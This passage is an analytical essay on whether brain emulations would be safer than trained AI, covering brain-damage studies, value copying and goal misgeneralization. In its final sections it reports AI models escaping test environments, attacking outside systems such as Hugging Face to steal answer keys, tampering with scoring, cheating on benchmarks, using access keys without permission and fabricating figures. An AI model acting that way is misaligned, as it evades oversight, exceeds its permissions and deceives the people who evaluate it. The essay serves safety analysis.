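Some people think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because computers would be slower and its effects more gradual. Suppose a law firm obtains the first emulated lawyer when its computers can run her at only a tenth of human speed. She would be a curiosity, and legislators would have years to decide whether she can sign a contract. If she instead arrived when the firm's computers were ten thousand times faster than that, the firm could have a thousand copies of her working at normal human speed within a week.

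The sceptical memo from 2026 gives a central estimate of 20,000 H100 chips per emulation, and it uses a forecast that the world will have the equivalent of about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. All of them together could run roughly 2,000 emulations. A thousand times as much computing power, with no better software, could run two million. This is still some reason to prefer an early arrival, but nobody knows how to bring one about. Sandberg's 2014 working paper, *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, described the project as "far outside current capabilities".

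Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because emulations of more people could then start running at about the same time. If scanning came first, laboratories might have stored scans of thousands of people by the time someone produced a working model of neurons. If scanning came last, the first person scanned might be the only one available, and whoever owned the scan could fill every computer with copies of her. Her flaws, or the owner's interests, would then matter much more.

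But scanning early has drawbacks. The 2026 memo warns that researchers might discover, after the brain was gone, that they had failed to record an important molecule. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online guide to an earlier chapter of Bostrom's book, repeats his point that the order in which the technologies arrive also affects how much warning people get. If the scans were already stored and the computers already built, one advance in modelling could turn all the scans into running minds at once. Developing modelling last, which gives the most varied population, might therefore also give people the least warning.

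The other condition is computer security. Emulations would need computing power as people need land and food. Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could protect their computers, but more likely to destabilise relations between countries if computing power were easy to steal. An emulation could use stolen computing power to run copies of itself, which could then steal more. A government or a criminal gang could also steal an emulated weapons engineer and put her to work.

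Poor security would also make AI built from scratch more dangerous, possibly even more so, so it isn't enough to conclude that emulations would be the worse of the two. The 2026 memo assumes that a leading language model runs on 8 to 16 H100s. By its figures, a thief who gained control of 20,000 of these chips could run either one emulation or between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of the language model.

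Eckersley and Sandberg's advice on secrecy also depends on computer security. If people can secure the computers that run emulations, publishing the technology would make it safer, presumably because no single group could monopolise it. If they can't, publishing might help attackers most. Eckersley and Sandberg cite some arguments that computers can be secured, and tentatively recommend open science and open-source software.

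### The trouble with partial success

One writer who argues that emulation research is net harmful fears something close to publishing everything. The writer does not object to emulations themselves. An emulation would be "aligned or mostly-aligned AGI, in a sense", meaning that it would already want roughly what people want. The writer accepts that an uploaded person would be dangerously powerful and cut off from the rest of humanity, but thinks the risk would probably be worth taking, given the danger from other AI.

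The objection is that researchers would learn to reproduce some parts of the brain's machinery long before others, and AI companies could use those parts to build more capable systems that had no human motives. On this view, solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be excellent, but solving 5% to 95% of them would be bad, and a project that makes progress is much more likely to stop in that range. Others doubt that AI developers would learn so much. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarises a 2019 workshop at which Sandberg and Randal Koene, the founder of the Carboncopies Foundation, concluded that emulation might not help AI research much, since it depends more on copying what neurons do than on understanding the brain's algorithms. The 2026 memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. It assumes that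 neuroscience accounts for about 3% of AI progress and that $100 million is about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience, which together give 0.2% of a year. That is reassuring about a modest grant, but the net-harm argument is mainly about projects that get a long way, and those would cost far more.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that resembles the brain, agrees that a project to build complete emulations would probably do harm, but he makes an exception for some kinds of connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring. He thinks the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm that would be dangerous for AI developers to understand, but small laboratories have already studied its circuits so closely that a complete wiring diagram would reveal little more. He expects a diagram to be more useful for the parts of the brain that produce basic human drives, which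 consist of a few thousand groups of neurons with specialised jobs, such as keeping track of loneliness. He estimates that researchers characterise about ten of these groups a year, so covering them all would take centuries. A wiring diagram could show researchers which groups to study first, and might eventually help explain where compassion comes from.

The net-harm article is somewhat sympathetic to this exception. But the exception supports only one part of emulation research and does little to support emulations themselves. If Byrnes is right, AI built from scratch would benefit most, because its designers could try to give it something like the drives that make people kind. If they succeeded, emulations' supposed advantage would shrink.

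The net-harm article also warns that a real project might produce emulations that don't work quite as human minds do. Researchers who could not work out how some part of the brain functions might train a neural network to fill the gap, and it is easier to train a network to be useful than to train it to work as the human part did. The author imagines a system that is just like a human for thirty seconds and then slowly drifts as its inhuman way of learning takes over. At the 2019 workshop, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of two organisations concerned with existential risk, also wondered about highly capable emulations that weren't quite human, and what would happen if giving up some of their humanity brought them an advantage.

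This seems to me a more serious problem for the safety case than ideas leaking to AI companies, because it concerns what people would actually be comparing.

If companies train an emulation to fill its gaps, it could have a human's memories and manner without changing its mind the way a human does. The claim that emulation is close to all-or-nothing depends on such systems being of little use, but training makes useful ones easier to build.

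### Arriving after other AI

The 2026 memo puts most weight on timing. It predicts human-level AI built from scratch within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10, and estimates that a human emulation would be decades away without help from such AI. Even superintelligent AI could not produce one overnight. Researchers would have to grow neurons in the laboratory to learn how they change with experience, and each batch takes one to three months to mature. They would then have to scan and emulate at least one mouse, check its behaviour, and spend months preparing and imaging a human brain. The memo estimates that all this would take about six months if everything worked the first time, and more realistically over a year.

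Other experts also doubt that emulations will arrive before human-level AI. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a collection of expert forecasts, reports that emulations may never exist and that, if they do, they will probably come in the distant future, after human-level AI, or both. Mineault and colleagues cite a workshop that rated emulation as potentially neuroscience's most important contribution to AI safety, but also the least technically feasible.

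Emulations that arrived after AI would have to compete with the AI that helped to create them. The memo estimates that running one would cost about $40,000 an hour, compared with $200 an hour for a senior professional. At the end of 2026, one per cent of the world's AI chips could run about 20 emulations. Tallinn had similarly doubted that emulation could help people keep up with AI, and said that little could have been done to help horses compete with cars.

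An emulation would therefore be worth having only for work that required a human mind. The memo's author considers four things an emulation might offer: a particular person's identity and expertise, human values, familiar and limited abilities, and public trust. The author dismisses the last two, arguing that engineers could more easily build predictable limits into a machine and that biological people with AI tools could provide oversight the public would accept.

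That leaves the person's identity and values, and the author sees little use for either during the transition to advanced AI. Copies of trusted people would be too few and too slow to do much of the work. A slightly inaccurate copy might be "effectively drunk or insane", and an accurate one might not stay trustworthy in such strange circumstances. Enhancing an emulation into a safe superintelligence would require everyone else to stop improving AI systems that were already better. Researchers can study human values by interviewing living people, which, unlike emulating them, would not kill them.

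Apart from cost and delay, the memo's case rests on doubts about emulations' accuracy and character, which Bostrom shared, and on the claim that researchers can inspect and test language models more thoroughly than they could a copied brain. So it is fair to call the case for relying on emulations during the transition "weak". The memo gives less reason to think that an accurate emulation would be more dangerous than the AI that exists alongside it.

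### What a hundred million dollars would buy

The memo does describe one situation in which emulations might matter a great deal. In it, governments recognise the danger of more advanced AI and agree to a global moratorium on developing it, which lasts long enough for researchers to build and use emulations. The memo then estimates how much spending $100 million on emulation now would help.

The estimate is 0.3 basis points per billion dollars (bp/bn). A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so a billion dollars spent at that rate would reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, by 0.003 percentage points.

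The calculation starts from the time that the money would save. The author thinks $100 million spent before human-level AI arrives would bring emulations forward by about 0.3 months, or nine days, because later AI could redo most of the work. If the moratorium lasted indefinitely, nine days would make no difference, and if it collapsed early, the emulations would be too late anyway. The time matters only if the moratorium would have collapsed in those nine days. If *h* is the chance of collapse per month, *T* is the time needed to build emulations and Δ is the time saved, the probability of that is approximately

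V = hΔe^(−hT).

This reaches its maximum, Δ/(eT), when h = 1/T. With T at 12 months and Δ at 0.3, the maximum is about 0.9%. The timing is unlikely to be so convenient, so the author uses 0.3%.

The author then assumes a 10% chance that emulations would be useful in principle and, if they were, a 10% chance that world politics would permit a moratorium. In that situation, having emulations before the moratorium collapsed would reduce existential risk by 1,000 basis points, or ten percentage points. Multiplying everything together gives

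0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 0.03 basis points

for $100 million, which is 0.3 for a billion. The first dollars do more than the later ones: the same method gives 1.5 bp/bn for an investment of $10 million and 0.05 for a billion. The author thinks the smallest of these might be worth making.

The author calls this framework "deliberately very stylized", and its result is proportional to each guess. Someone who gave emulations a 50% chance of being useful would get 1.5 bp/bn for the $100 million. Most of the disagreement about safety is over that input, the chance that copies of trusted people would provide a safety benefit that nobody could get more cheaply. The author chose the figure before doing the multiplication, so the low result is an argument about where to spend money.

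The author says they wrote the memo with the language model Claude Opus 4.6. They say the ideas are their own and that they edited the main text extensively, but that Claude mostly wrote the appendices, which are less polished. One of those appendices contains the detailed working behind the estimate of 10,000 to 40,000 chips per emulation. The estimate may still be right, but this is a reason to treat it as a rough guide until a specialist has checked it.

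### If emulations could come first

Hilton's *Whole brain emulation* (2022), written for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on how to do good with their careers, took a less negative view. Hilton adapted most of his considerations from Bostrom, including the danger that emulation research would lead to neuromorphic AI and the prospect of having to survive first the arrival of emulations and then the arrival of more capable AI. He was reasonably confident that research on governing emulations could be important, but unsure whether anyone should try to speed up the technology.

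One of his considerations in favour is that society would have some time to prepare for human emulation, because researchers would very probably emulate a simple animal such as the roundworm first. But the worm has turned out to be harder to emulate than that suggests, and, as Eon's fruit fly showed, people can mistake a much simpler system for an emulation.

Hilton thought work on emulation could be extremely valuable if other forms of AI were very dangerous and the research made it substantially more likely that emulations would arrive first. Events since 2022 have made the second condition much harder to believe. A moratorium of the kind the 2026 memo describes might make it somewhat more plausible again, by holding other AI below superintelligence while emulation caught up. The memo starts from a different view of emulation than Hilton does, but both place most of its value in a world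 where something delays other AI.

The assessments are less contradictory than they seem because they address different questions. Eth asked how safe an emulation would be, while the net-harm article and the memo are about whether people should work towards one. The table's last column gives the development that would do most to overturn each verdict, by the assessor's own reasoning.

| Assessor | Date | Verdict | What would reverse it |
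|---|---|---|---|
| Salamon | Undated talk | A period with emulations would probably improve the odds | Competition or editing strips emulations of human values |
| Bostrom | 2014 | The supposed safety advantages are doubtful | Good motives reliably survive copying and enhancement |
| Eckersley and Sandberg | 2014 | Comparatively safe if computers are secure, and safer if it comes soon | Computing power proves easy to steal |
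| Eth | 2017 | Generally safe if built correctly | Useful copies turn out to lack human values |
| Hilton | 2022 | Governance research is worthwhile, but speeding up the technology may not be | Other AI looks very dangerous and research could put emulations first |
| Net-harm article | 2025 or 2026 | A finished emulation would help, but research towards one does harm by default | Researchers find a direct route with no useful partial results |
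| Byrnes | 2025 or 2026 | Research aimed at full emulation is probably harmful, but some connectomics is worthwhile | Wiring diagrams give away how the cortex learns |
| 2026 memo | 2026 | The safety case is weak and large early investments are poor value | A lasting global moratorium, and work that only trusted human copies could do |

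## Whether copying a brain copies its values

Eth's confidence in emulations and Bostrom's doubts both depend on whether a copy good enough to do a person's job would also keep that person's values.

Copying a brain could get round the value specification problem, because modellers could reproduce a person's values without having to describe them. A photocopier can reproduce a contract in a language its user can't read, because the meaning depends on the marks on the page and the machine reproduces the marks. A nurse's concern for her patients presumably depends in a similar way on how her neurons connect and respond. If modellers reproduced all of that, they would reproduce her concern too.

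A brain scan could miss some details, and makers who don't understand how the brain produces values would not know whether a missing detail was trivial or changed the person's values. They also couldn't check by comparing the copy with the original, because nobody can read a person's values from a brain scan.

Mineault and colleagues warn that a copy might behave in unintended ways if its makers captured physical details incorrectly or gave it different inputs. They note that even identical twins can lead very different lives. The comparison is a little unfair to emulation, since twins share genes, while a scan would capture an adult brain already shaped by experience. The warning about physical details is harder to answer because it depends on which details matter for values.

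### The parts of a brain closest to motive

Some of the relevant circuits are in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, near the midline. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) write in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* that neurons there represent the emotional value of what a person senses. The region also sends signals to deeper areas that produce the body's emotional responses.

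Modellers could not preserve a person's character just by copying the ventromedial prefrontal cortex carefully. In *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression*, Miller, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 61 published cases in which someone became aggressive or irritable after a local brain injury. The injuries were widely scattered, with 23 in the frontal lobe and 22 in the temporal lobe. The researchers used brain scans of 1,000 healthy people to work out which other regions each injured spot normally works with, and found that the injuries fell into two groups. In the larger group, of 47 patients, most of the injured spots normally work with the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, and 25 of the patients had reportedly committed crimes. An error some distance from this region might therefore still disturb what it does. However, published case reports are a selected sample, so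 they cannot be used to estimate how often such injuries change behaviour.

Character may also depend on chemistry that electron microscopes largely miss, including signals that spread through whole regions of the brain and change how strongly cells react. *The origins of evil*, an analysis of brain injuries that preceded antisocial behaviour, links different groups of injuries to different maps of receptors and related molecules. This suggests that two brains with the same wiring but different receptors could differ in character, but the link is a statistical association, and the paper recommends studies that follow patients over time. According to Schons, no wiring diagram included molecular labels as of October 2025.

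Schons grades brain models by their accuracy on several dimensions. Three of them bear closely on motives.

| Kind of model | How connections change | Chemical signals | Cell types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, such as a language model | They stay fixed | None | One |
| Simple, loosely based on biology | Briefly | One | Neurons that excite and neurons that inhibit |
| Complex, guided by biology | Over a medium term | Several | Many kinds of neuron |
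| Faithful emulation | They grow and disappear, as in a brain | Several systems that affect one another | Many kinds of neuron and other cells |

He considers no existing model fully accurate. His guide also leaves out hormones, many of which come from glands outside the skull. A scan of the brain alone would not record how much stress hormone a person's adrenal glands usually release. The modellers would have to choose a level, and a poor choice might make a calm person's emulation permanently anxious.

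The body may also influence how people make decisions. Neurologists at the University of Iowa asked people to choose cards from several decks, some of which pay well at first but lose money in the long run. After some practice, healthy people begin to sweat slightly while considering a bad deck, and they learn to avoid it. People with damage to the ventromedial region do not develop this warning reaction, and they keep choosing the bad decks. The sweat may be a by-product of a process inside the brain, in which case a virtual body could do without it. But if the brain relies on feeling the body react, an emulation would need a body that reacted in the same way.

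Learning involves even slower processes, in which neurons switch genes on and off and grow or lose connections over minutes, hours and days. A model limited to fast electrical signals might answer its first few questions exactly as the original person would have. But it would form no lasting memories, so it could not feel guilty next week about a promise it broke today, or change its mind after a friend's criticism.

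### Skill without conscience

The all-or-nothing argument assumes that skill and conscience would fail together, but neurologists have found that some injuries and diseases damage one much more than the other.

Koenigs and colleagues studied six adults with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex on both sides. Their IQs ranged from 84 to 143. Earlier research had found that such patients still know social and moral rules. A clinician interviewed the six, consulted their relatives, and rated their capacity for empathy, embarrassment and guilt in everyday life. Five had severe impairments in all three, and the sixth had mild or moderate ones.

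The researchers gave these patients 50 imaginary scenarios and asked whether they would take a certain action in each. Twelve healthy people and twelve people with brain damage elsewhere answered the same questions. Eighteen scenarios had no moral content. Eleven were moral but impersonal, such as diverting a runaway boxcar from five people towards one. The other 21 involved harming someone directly, for example by pushing a person off a bridge to stop the boxcar.

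The three groups gave similar answers to the first 29 scenarios. On the 21 personal ones, the ventromedial patients' odds of approving the action were 2.8 times those of healthy people and 3.3 times those of the other brain-damaged group. All of this difference came from 13 hard cases, such as smothering one's baby to save several people, where the ratios rose to 4.7 and 5.4. In the eight easy cases, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, the ventromedial patients rejected the action every time.

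Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients were relying on explicit rules. A rule against harming people is enough to settle the easy cases. In the hard ones, that rule conflicts with a rule in favour of saving more lives, and most people decide partly by their emotional aversion to the act. If that is right, an emulation with the same defect could pass a long interview about ethics, as long as most of the questions had obvious answers.

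The study had only six patients, its scenarios were imaginary, and approving of a sacrifice that saves lives does not make someone wicked. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that these patients behaved differently in the ultimatum game, in which one player offers to split a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. With real money to lose, they rejected unfair offers more often than other people did, so a simple lack of emotion cannot explain both results. Koenigs and colleagues think the damage both weakens concern for others and makes anger harder to control, which would be a bad combination in an emulation.

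The review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reports that patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage judge most moral dilemmas normally, except those involving serious bodily harm. But they tend to judge actions by their results and overlook what people intended. For example, they might forgive a nurse who tried to poison a patient and failed.

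Injury in infancy can do more harm. In 1999 neurologists at the University of Iowa described two young adults with early damage to the front of the brain. A vehicle had run over one of them when she was 15 months old, and surgeons had removed a tumour from the other when he was three months old. Both grew up in stable homes with well-adjusted siblings and performed normally on most tests of intellectual ability. Yet both stole, lied constantly, attacked people and neglected their own children, and neither showed remorse. They reasoned about moral dilemmas mainly in terms of avoiding punishment, as ten-year-olds typically do.

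The same neurologists had seen more than 25 people injured in adulthood. Those patients seldom stole or turned violent, and any harm from their poor decisions usually fell on themselves. They had learned the rules before the injury and could still recall them. An emulation of an adult would begin with whatever the scanned person had learned, so a modelling error might resemble a late injury more than an early one. This is mildly reassuring about scanned adults, but less so about the proposal to skip scanning and simulate a nervous system's development from the beginning, because a mind that grew up with faulty circuits might never learn what other people's interests were. The contrast is suggestive at best, since it rests on only two patients with early injuries and two similar cases in the earlier literature.

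The behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia damages the front of the brain and changes how people act, often while their memory is still fairly good. In *Criminal Behavior in Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease*, Liljegren, Naasan and colleagues (2015) searched the records of 2,397 patients at a San Francisco clinic for words such as "arrest", "theft" and "violence". Of 171 patients with the behavioural variant, 64 (37.4%) had done something criminal since falling ill, compared with 42 of 545 patients (7.7%) with Alzheimer's disease. Criminal behaviour was among the first signs of illness in 14% of the patients with the behavioural variant and 2% of those with Alzheimer's.

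Patients with the behavioural variant often did fairly well on standard tests of memory and planning, and some could say that what they had done was wrong. One man repeatedly asked strangers for their phone numbers and told the police that he felt no remorse.

Liljegren and colleagues defined crime very broadly, including traffic violations and urinating in public, and only 6.4% of the patients with the behavioural variant had been violent or threatened violence. But the difference between the two diseases has also been found in other countries. Schroeter, Žuvela and Szabo (2025), in *Criminal minds in dementia*, combined 14 studies and found average rates of 52.8% for the behavioural variant and 12.3% for Alzheimer's. The studies' methods varied a great deal, so the gap is more reliable than either figure.

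### What an employer would notice

These patients show that someone can keep much of their intelligence and know the rules, yet lose most of what made them follow the rules. An emulation could therefore lack its template's conscience and still pass tests of competence, and it might describe that conscience accurately when asked.

Commercial demand would make this more likely. Suppose a firm buys an emulated accountant. If she adds up columns wrongly, the firm will find out within days and demand a correction. If she no longer minds deceiving people, the firm may not find out until she has a good opportunity to deceive someone, and some firms might prefer her that way. The company that makes her will therefore hear far more complaints about arithmetic than about dishonesty, and its engineers will spend their time fixing the arithmetic.

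The same evidence also gives some support to the other side. The two people with early injuries could not hold jobs because they broke rules and failed to turn up. Patients injured as adults did well on intelligence tests but chose badly in the card game, where rewards and losses built up over time. Practical judgement seems to need some of the same circuits as moral motivation, so a company that wanted to sell an emulated chief executive would have a commercial reason to get those circuits right.

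That reason would be weaker for narrower jobs. An employer could give an emulated accountant one set of books at a time, check her work, and restart her from the same saved state every morning. Her unreliability would then do little harm, and her arithmetic would still be worth paying for. The first useful emulations may well do such work, because it demands the least accuracy in the copying. So the all-or-nothing argument looks fairly good for emulations that would run their own affairs, but rather poor for those under close supervision. The danger would come if someone later gave a supervised emulation more independence because her work had been excellent.

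### Filling the gaps by training

Modellers will probably never have all the data they want. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that, for physical and ethical reasons, it will never be possible to record individual cells throughout a human brain. Modellers are therefore tempted to fill the gaps with trained networks. Some modellers of the fly brain have already set their parameters by training the model to behave like a fly or to perform a task well.

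Machine learning weakens the claim that an emulation inherits its template's motives when training supplies something the scan did not contain. The software that traces neurons also uses machine learning, but people can check its output against the scanned images, so the claim still holds there.

An emulation is supposed to inherit a person's values because its makers copy whatever in the brain produces them. An emulated nurse would then care about her patients because the original nurse did. If her makers replaced part of what produced that care with a trained network, the training objective would shape that part instead. Training for usefulness would favour whatever made her useful, which might not be the original nurse's way of learning.

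Training the network to imitate the nurse would be better, but imitation can only be as good as the examples. An accountant, for instance, may never have had a chance to steal without being caught. One network might reproduce her honesty and another only a fear of auditors, and both would fit every record of her life. They would behave differently the first day that nobody was checking the books. Researchers already know this failure in trained systems as goal misgeneralization, and using training to fill gaps in an emulation would introduce it there too.

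How much this matters depends on where the gaps are. A trained substitute for part of the visual system might not change a person's character. But the scan would reveal least about chemistry, hormones and slow learning, which are also most closely tied to motive. An emulation with trained substitutes for all three would be partly an AI built from scratch, and knowledge of human nature would be a poor guide to that part.

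### How much damage a character can survive

Proponents can reply, as Eth does, that brains are resilient, and the studies of patients give this considerable support, even where character is concerned. Alzheimer's disease eventually destroys much of a person's memory, yet about 92% of the Alzheimer's patients in the San Francisco records had no recorded criminal behaviour. When there was some, confusion was often the cause. One 83-year-old woman, confused but still generous, filled a cart with groceries for a food bank, found that the shop had no donation point, and left without paying to take the cart to one across the street.

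In Koenigs and colleagues' study, a comparison group of twelve people with damage to other parts of the brain judged the scenarios much as healthy people did. Damage can even make someone more reluctant to do harm. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) reports on patients who had lost function in the hippocampus, a structure essential to memory. In moral dilemmas, these patients approved of harming one person to save others less often than healthy people did, and their skin responses showed stronger emotion. Miller and colleagues note that many patients with injuries to the front of the brain never become aggressive.

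This reply is weak because a modelling error would differ from a wound. A stroke destroys one area and leaves the rest working normally, but an error in the equation for one receptor would affect every cell with that receptor at the same time. Drugs and hormonal disorders are probably a closer comparison, and they can change personality without destroying any tissue. A living brain also adapts after an injury, while an emulation whose connections changed in the wrong way might adapt badly or not at all.

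The reply is therefore good reason to think that an emulation's character could survive many small, scattered mistakes. It is a much weaker reason to think that character could survive a single systematic mistake in the chemistry of emotion or learning. Nobody knows which kind of mistake would be more common.

### A test that would decide the matter

Researchers could settle the question by comparing how an emulation and the person she was copied from behave in situations that test their conscience. Scanning destroys the brain, so they would have to study the person before the scan, perhaps for years. They would also have to withhold some of the results from the modellers so that nobody could tune the emulation to match them.

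Testers would also need to decide how closely an emulation must match the person it was copied from, because people are not perfectly consistent. A reasonable standard is that the emulation's results should differ from the person's no more than her own results differ when she repeats the tests some months later.

Competence tests and interviews would be a poor choice, because patients who feel little guilt do well on them. Checking for an individual's memories, as the Carboncopies Foundation proposes, would not be enough either, because a person can remember her whole life and no longer care about the people in it. The tests would have to offer real temptations, or ones that the emulation believed were real. They would also have to run for a long time, because problems can appear or worsen late. The girl who was run over seemed to recover within days, and her family noticed nothing unusual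 until she was three. The boy's behaviour grew much worse after he left school and lost the structure it had given his days.

Rare lapses would be hard to rule out. If an emulation resists all of *n* independent temptations, a tester can be 95% confident that her rate of lapses in similar situations is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 temptations. The emulation could face each one from the same saved state, but the original person could not, so any comparison of the two would rest on weaker evidence about the original.

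A second kind of test would examine what causes the emulation's good behaviour. If researchers switched off her ventromedial prefrontal cortex, she should approve more harmful acts in the hard cases but not in the easy ones, as Koenigs and colleagues' patients did. If she did not change, her good behaviour would be coming from somewhere else, perhaps from a network that someone had trained to fill a gap in the emulation.

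Researchers could try both tests on mice long before anyone scanned a person. They could record how a mouse treats its pups and cage-mates, scan its brain, and see whether the emulation treats them the same way and still does after a month of new experiences. If the emulation could run a maze like the original but ignored the pups, that would show that a copy can keep a skill but lose social motivation, at least in mice.

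## What it means that an emulation has no training objective

If an emulated nurse has the original nurse's motives, proponents can claim an advantage over trained AI because of how each acquires its goals. Developers give a trained system its goals indirectly, through a training objective, and find out afterwards what it has learned to pursue. The nurse had her goals before anyone scanned her, and the people around her had seen her act on them for years.

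The safety benefit of having no training objective depends on how badly training can go wrong and on whether an emulation would avoid the same kind of process.

### The right score and the wrong goal

Developers sometimes choose a bad objective, as the hospital did when it scored a machine on how few patients died in its wards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this goal misspecification. It cites an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback learned to persuade the people judging their answers, but did not get more answers right. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns its score without doing the intended task.

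Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the objective is correct. If two goals would earn the same score in every situation a system encounters during training, the score doesn't indicate which one its developers intended. The system may learn either, and nobody can tell which until it encounters a situation where they lead to different actions.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, using simple video games. In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of points. The researchers trained an agent, a program that chooses the character's moves, on levels that always had the coin at the far right. The agent became good at the game, but when the researchers put the coin in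 random places, it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The agent was trained on the correct objective, ten points for getting the coin. But going right earned the same points in every training level and was apparently easier to learn. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, so its failure was goal misgeneralization rather than incompetence.

A success rate can make the problem look like partial success. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a similar experiment in which the trained agent collected a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Many coins lie on the way to the end of the level, so an agent can collect them without pursuing them. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent got stuck or killed less often.

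Langosco and colleagues define the failure by comparing two explanations of what an agent does in a new environment. Let τ be the sequence of situations and actions. The agent might be pursuing some reward R, or it might be a mere "device" d, following a rule that aims at nothing. Averaging over all the possible rewards and all the possible rules gives

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R) and p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d),

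where η is how probable each reward or rule seemed beforehand. The agent has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little of the intended reward and p_agt(τ) is, on average, larger than p_dev(τ). In other words, it is evidently after something, and it is the wrong thing.

More varied training helps a great deal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could later find it anywhere. But these researchers already knew which two goals the training had failed to distinguish. In another game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in the training favoured colour over shape, and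 a developer who had never thought about that ambiguity would not have known to add examples that resolved it.

### Trained systems in 2025 and 2026

Language models have since provided more worrying examples. In 2025 Betley, Evans and colleagues took a well-behaved model and fine-tuned it (trained it a little further) on code with security holes. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts that the model then advised a bored user to try random expired medications, recommended theft and violence as ways to make money, and chose Hitler as its favourite historical figure. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

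*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports the same effect in three families of models, produced with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. The affected models could still refuse openly harmful requests, so a simple safety test might miss the change. The effect also varies from question to question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before the fine-tuning helped predict how well it would behave on particular questions afterwards. The new training seems to act partly on tendencies the model already had.

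Reward hacking can also spread beyond the tasks where a model learned it. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The researchers trained a large model in 80 of the company's training environments that they knew were open to cheating, and called the result Hacker-Opus. In simulated tests, Hacker-Opus broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems to steal an answer key, and tampered with the process that scored it. The version saved before this training never made an unauthorised attack.

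Yet Hacker-Opus misbehaved only on tasks that looked graded, and Qi and colleagues found it very hard to tell from ordinary tests that anything was wrong. Astral Codex Ten contrasts this with emergent misalignment, in which training on insecure code affected a model's conduct almost everywhere. At present, developers often don't know in advance which of these patterns a piece of training will produce.

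In July 2026 something similar happened without anyone planning it. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws on 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

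The agents could already produce the answers by cheating. METR concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring program worked, because the agents expected it to check whether they had found the answers in the intended way. The program did not check this, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that the attack did not improve the agents' scores. So the score OpenAI actually used explains their behavior no better than the purpose OpenAI had in mind, because they were pursuing a score they had partly imagined.

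OpenAI traces some of this behaviour to training. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without access to the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack.

OpenAI says only that this may have contributed, and METR did not try to confirm OpenAI's account. The conditions were also unusual, because OpenAI had left out safeguards that it uses with customers. It later found that its standard instructions and software could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Some agents that found the messages refused to join the attack and called it unethical.

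Anthropic had less success explaining its own incidents. In four cases, Claude models broke into real systems during security tests they had been told were simulations. Anthropic blames recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model explained away evidence that the systems were real. It found no single root cause of the biased reasoning, which did not become more common during the training runs it examined. Anthropic also had no warning from its tests before release. It would therefore be too simple to blame every failure of a trained system on a badly set reward.

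Estimates of how often models cheat vary widely. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, left files of ready-made answers where models would find them and did not forbid their use. 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ* reports that OpenAI's Astra cheated in 48.2% of trials and Grok 4.6 in 81.5%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* describes a newer comparison by the security company Gray Swan, in which the rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The two tests differ and cover mostly different models, so they do not show a trend, but the lowest figure suggests that developers can greatly reduce cheating in situations they know about.

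*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) is less hopeful, and treats reward hacking as a structural result of using capable models to optimise imperfect scores. In September OpenAI published six more cases and warned that they did not show how often its models misbehave. In one, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, a model looking for earnings figures used access keys without permission, then made the figures up when it still couldn't get them.

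### What an emulation would avoid

The makers of an emulated nurse would copy her kindness from a human nurse instead of rewarding her for seeming kind. So while they built her, she would have no score to cheat on and no narrow set of training situations from which to learn the wrong lesson.

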